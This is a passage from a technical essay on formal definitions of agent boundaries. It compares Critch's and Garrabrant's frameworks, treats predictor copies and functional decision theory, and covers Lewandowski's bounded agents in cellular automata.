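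which returns the world that would result if the agent were in state $g$ and the environment stayed the same. This is defined even if the agent is certain not to be in state $g$, so it avoids the $0/0$ that arises when an agent conditions on an action it knows it won't take. Critch compares the definition to a time-extended version of Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, each of which is one way of dividing the world into an agent that chooses freely and an environment.

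### Garrabrant's objections

Garrabrant accepts much of Critch's approach but would change three things. He thinks the boundary should belong to both the agent and the environment, although he calls this a philosophical nitpick. The two then can't vary independently, because they have to agree about the part they share. If $G_b$ and $E_b$ are the agent and environment states that are compatible with boundary state $b$, the possible world states are

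$$W=\bigcup_{b\in B} G_b\times E_b.$$

Suppose a robot's camera is on or off and the aisle is clear or blocked. The robot's memory can be 0 or 1 while the camera is on, but resets to 0 when the camera goes off. The camera belongs to both the agent and the environment. The world has six possible states, four with the camera on and two with it off. Critch's product $V\times B\times E$ would have eight states, including two that can't occur.

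Garrabrant's version therefore allows the number of possible insides to depend on the boundary. We could include a boundary state meaning "no robot", with only one possible inside. This partly answers Biehl's complaint that a factor has to exist before the glider does. Garrabrant's version is also further from the Cartesian split, because the agent and environment share something and can vary independently only if the boundary has no thickness.

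He also objects to treating viscera, boundary and environment as physical nodes, and would prefer to treat them as features of the world, meaning any properties of its state. In his earlier work on finite factored sets, which describe a world as a combination of independent factors, he was largely looking for the one true factorization. He now doubts that it will be so simple, and expects that we may need several factorizations with no finer one underlying them all.

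In the earlier world of two lamps, for example, a factorization that included lamp 1, lamp 2 and whether the lamps differ would have eight combinations, but the lamps have only four possible states. If there is no privileged list of parts, there are more candidate boundaries, which makes the charge harder to answer. Garrabrant also admits that finite factored sets can't yet express which way information flows, so he sees why Critch had to use nodes.

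Garrabrant's remaining objection is that the definition takes time as given. He thinks time and boundaries are both mostly about screening off, so a theory should explain them together. In finite factored sets, the history of a feature is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Two features are orthogonal (similar to independent) if their histories share no factors. One feature comes before another if its history is contained in the other's.

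This removes the clock, but the order of events now depends on the factorization. Lamp 2 comes before "the lamps differ" if the factors are lamp 1 and lamp 2, but after it if the factors are lamp 1 and "the lamps differ". Deriving time this way therefore makes the choice of factorization even more important. Garrabrant says that if simple notions of time lead to something interesting about boundaries, that is better than saying nothing.

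Dalrymple notes in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* that a partial order of causes, his preferred replacement for the single clock, may be enough for his purposes. With a single clock, a timestamp error can look like infiltration. Suppose that at each step a sensor copies a fresh random bit from the environment, and one step later the memory copies the sensor. Infiltration is zero. But if someone stamps the memory's log one step too early, the recorded memory at time $t+1$ matches the environment at time $t$, while the recorded sensor still shows the previous bit, so infiltration appears to be 1 bit per step. A partial order would record only that the environment affects the sensor and the sensor affects the memory, which is true even if the timestamps are wrong. It would still need a description of the world as separate events, and Dalrymple doesn't give formulas for leakage in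 this form.

### A copy of the agent in the environment

Prediction makes time and boundaries harder to handle. Episode 9 of the podcast AXRP (2021), an interview with Garrabrant, opens with the example of a chess player whose current move is influenced by a guess about the opponent's next move. The hardest case is a predictor that has an exact copy of the agent.

Suppose a robot's memory bit $V$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and never changes. The robot chooses the left aisle if $V=0$ and the right aisle if $V=1$. A computer elsewhere in the warehouse holds an exact copy $C$ of the memory and runs the same program. It outputs a prediction $R$ at the same moment as the robot makes its choice $A$. A crane then puts a crate in the predicted aisle, $K$, just as the robot drives in. With a prime for the next state,

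$$V'=V,\quad A'=V,\qquad C'=C,\quad R'=C,\quad K'=R.$$

If we count the computer, crane and crate as environment, infiltration is zero, because $V$ already determines the robot's next state. Exfiltration is also zero, because $C$ and $R$ determine the environment's next state. But the environment contains the robot's choice before the robot makes it, since $I(A';E)=1$ bit, and the crate is always in the way.

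Infiltration can detect a predictor only if the predictor has information that isn't in the agent's own state. For example, if the robot reverses its choice one time in ten, according to a random number that the computer had access to in advance, infiltration is about 0.47 bits.

*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* defines a "precise" agent as one that responds deterministically to its environment, and counts people as precise agents. It assumes that a detailed enough description of the environment determines everything the agent observes and does.

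If the computer got its copy by scanning the robot, exfiltration would be 1 bit at the moment of the scan. But the robot and the copy may have left the factory with the same memory, in which case no information ever crossed the boundary. Garrabrant suggests that we might count the history of an agent's development as part of its boundary, which would then include the factory.

Critch's remarks on functional decision theory suggest another option, which is to put the copy inside the boundary. Functional decision theory, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in 2017, tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that the procedure runs. According to Critch, an agent that thinks this way draws its boundary around every part of the world that runs the same function, and considers all of them to be itself. The measures allow this as well:

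| Where the copy goes | Viscera | Active boundary | Environment | Infiltration | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | $V$ | $A$ | $C,R,K$ | 0 | 0 |
| Inside, with its prediction as an action | $V,C$ | $A,R$ | $K$ | 0 | 0 |
| Inside, with its prediction as environment | $V,C$ | $A$ | $R,K$ | 0 | 1 bit when the computer predicts |

So the robot alone has a perfect boundary, and so does the robot together with its copy. A commenter on *Boundaries vs Frames* thought a good definition might allow two equally valid boundaries in the same world, but these two give different answers about what would have happened if the robot had chosen the other aisle. If the copy is outside the boundary, we change $A$ and leave $R$ alone, so the robot avoids the crate. If the robot and its copy are one agent making one choice, we change both, and the crate is still in the way.

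Each answer fits a different experiment. If someone edits the robot's memory, the copy doesn't change, and the robot escapes. If someone changes the program at the factory, both machines change. The robot would also keep working if someone smashed the computer, so the copy seems to be outside the boundary for questions about the robot's survival. Critch says that identical twins who always make the same choice should count as one organism "for that decision". This qualification is sensible, but it makes the boundary depend on the decision, so one fixed factorization isn't enough.

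It is also unclear how two algorithms could recognise that they are running the same function. Critch's short answer is that they need to draw boundaries in an abstract space of algorithms to mark off their inputs, outputs and internal parts. Critch's example of such a space is the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to worlds that shorter programs can generate. Critch admits that functional decision theory "sort of punts the problem" by moving the boundary from physical space into algorithm space.

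That approach can also be accused of assuming the split. Suppose two robots run the same code, but one has a stored setting of 3 and the other has 7. They run the same function if the setting counts as an input, but different functions if it counts as part of the program. Someone has to decide where the program ends before asking whether there are two copies of it.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* leaves the copy outside and records the similarity in the agent's beliefs. For an agent with policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$, and prior beliefs $w$, the degree of functional similarity is

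$$\log_2\frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}.$$

If the robot has one of two equally likely programs and the computer always has the same program as the robot, the measure equals $\log_2\frac{1/2}{1/4}=1$ bit. It therefore detects the copy that infiltration misses. But it equals zero if we already know which program both machines have, and it also equals 1 bit if the computer always has the opposite program. A second version compares how far we can compress the two programs together with how far we can compress them separately, which would detect a copy even when we already know the program.

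These beliefs can change what an agent should do. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two copies receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 3 and the other receives nothing. An agent that expects its opponent to make the same choice with probability $q$ expects a payoff of $2q$ from cooperating and $3-2q$ from defecting, so it should cooperate if $q$ is above 0.75. This reasoning treats the agent's own choice as evidence about the other's, which critics of evidential decision theory reject.

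The agent can therefore take its copy into account without counting it as part of itself, which solves the problem of the copy. But the theory keeps most of the Cartesian split. It still divides every possible universe into a policy and an environment that exchange actions and percepts, and it leaves out the possibility that the environment modifies the agent.

### A bounded agent inside a computation

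Lewandowski and colleagues start with a world that contains no agents at all. Their world is a set of cells, each containing one of a finite number of symbols, and a function $T$ that gives the next state of the whole world. Let $F$ be a finite set of cells and $\omega|_F$ the contents of those cells in world state $\omega$. The set $F$ has a boundaried Markov process with horizon $k$ if there is another finite set of cells, $b^k(F)$, such that

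$$T^{(k)}(\omega)|_F=T_F^k\big(\omega|_F,\;\omega|_{b^k(F)}\big)\quad\text{for every world state }\omega.$$

The current contents of $F$ and its boundary determine the contents of $F$ after $k$ steps. In the Game of Life, the boundary of a 10 × 10 patch contains 44 cells for one step and 800 cells for ten steps. The boundary grows with the number of steps because the patch and its one-step boundary determine the patch's next state but not the boundary's.

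Lewandowski and colleagues place an agent in this world by choosing a finite set of cells for its internal state, another for its inputs and another for its outputs. One function updates the internal state and another produces the outputs. Their proof that such an agent is equivalent to a standard one requires the input cells to be exactly the boundary of the internal cells for some horizon. The agent is bounded because its internal state is finite. A 10 × 10 patch has $2^{100}$ possible states, which limits what an agent inside it can remember, however large the world is.

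This construction avoids one part of the charge, because a single law governs the agent and its surroundings, and both consist of the same kind of cell. But the theorist still has to choose which cells make up the agent, and those cells stay the same for all time, so a glider would soon move out of them.

The boundary also never leaks, because every influence on the patch counts as an input. Suppose a glider crosses the ring and scrambles the pattern inside. The glider counts as an observation, and the update function still describes the patch correctly, because that function is just the Game of Life applied to those cells. The definition therefore can't distinguish a working agent from a destroyed one, whereas Critch's decision rule can stop fitting a robot that breaks down. Lewandowski and colleagues don't need that distinction, because they are studying how an agent's limited size affects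 what it can learn.
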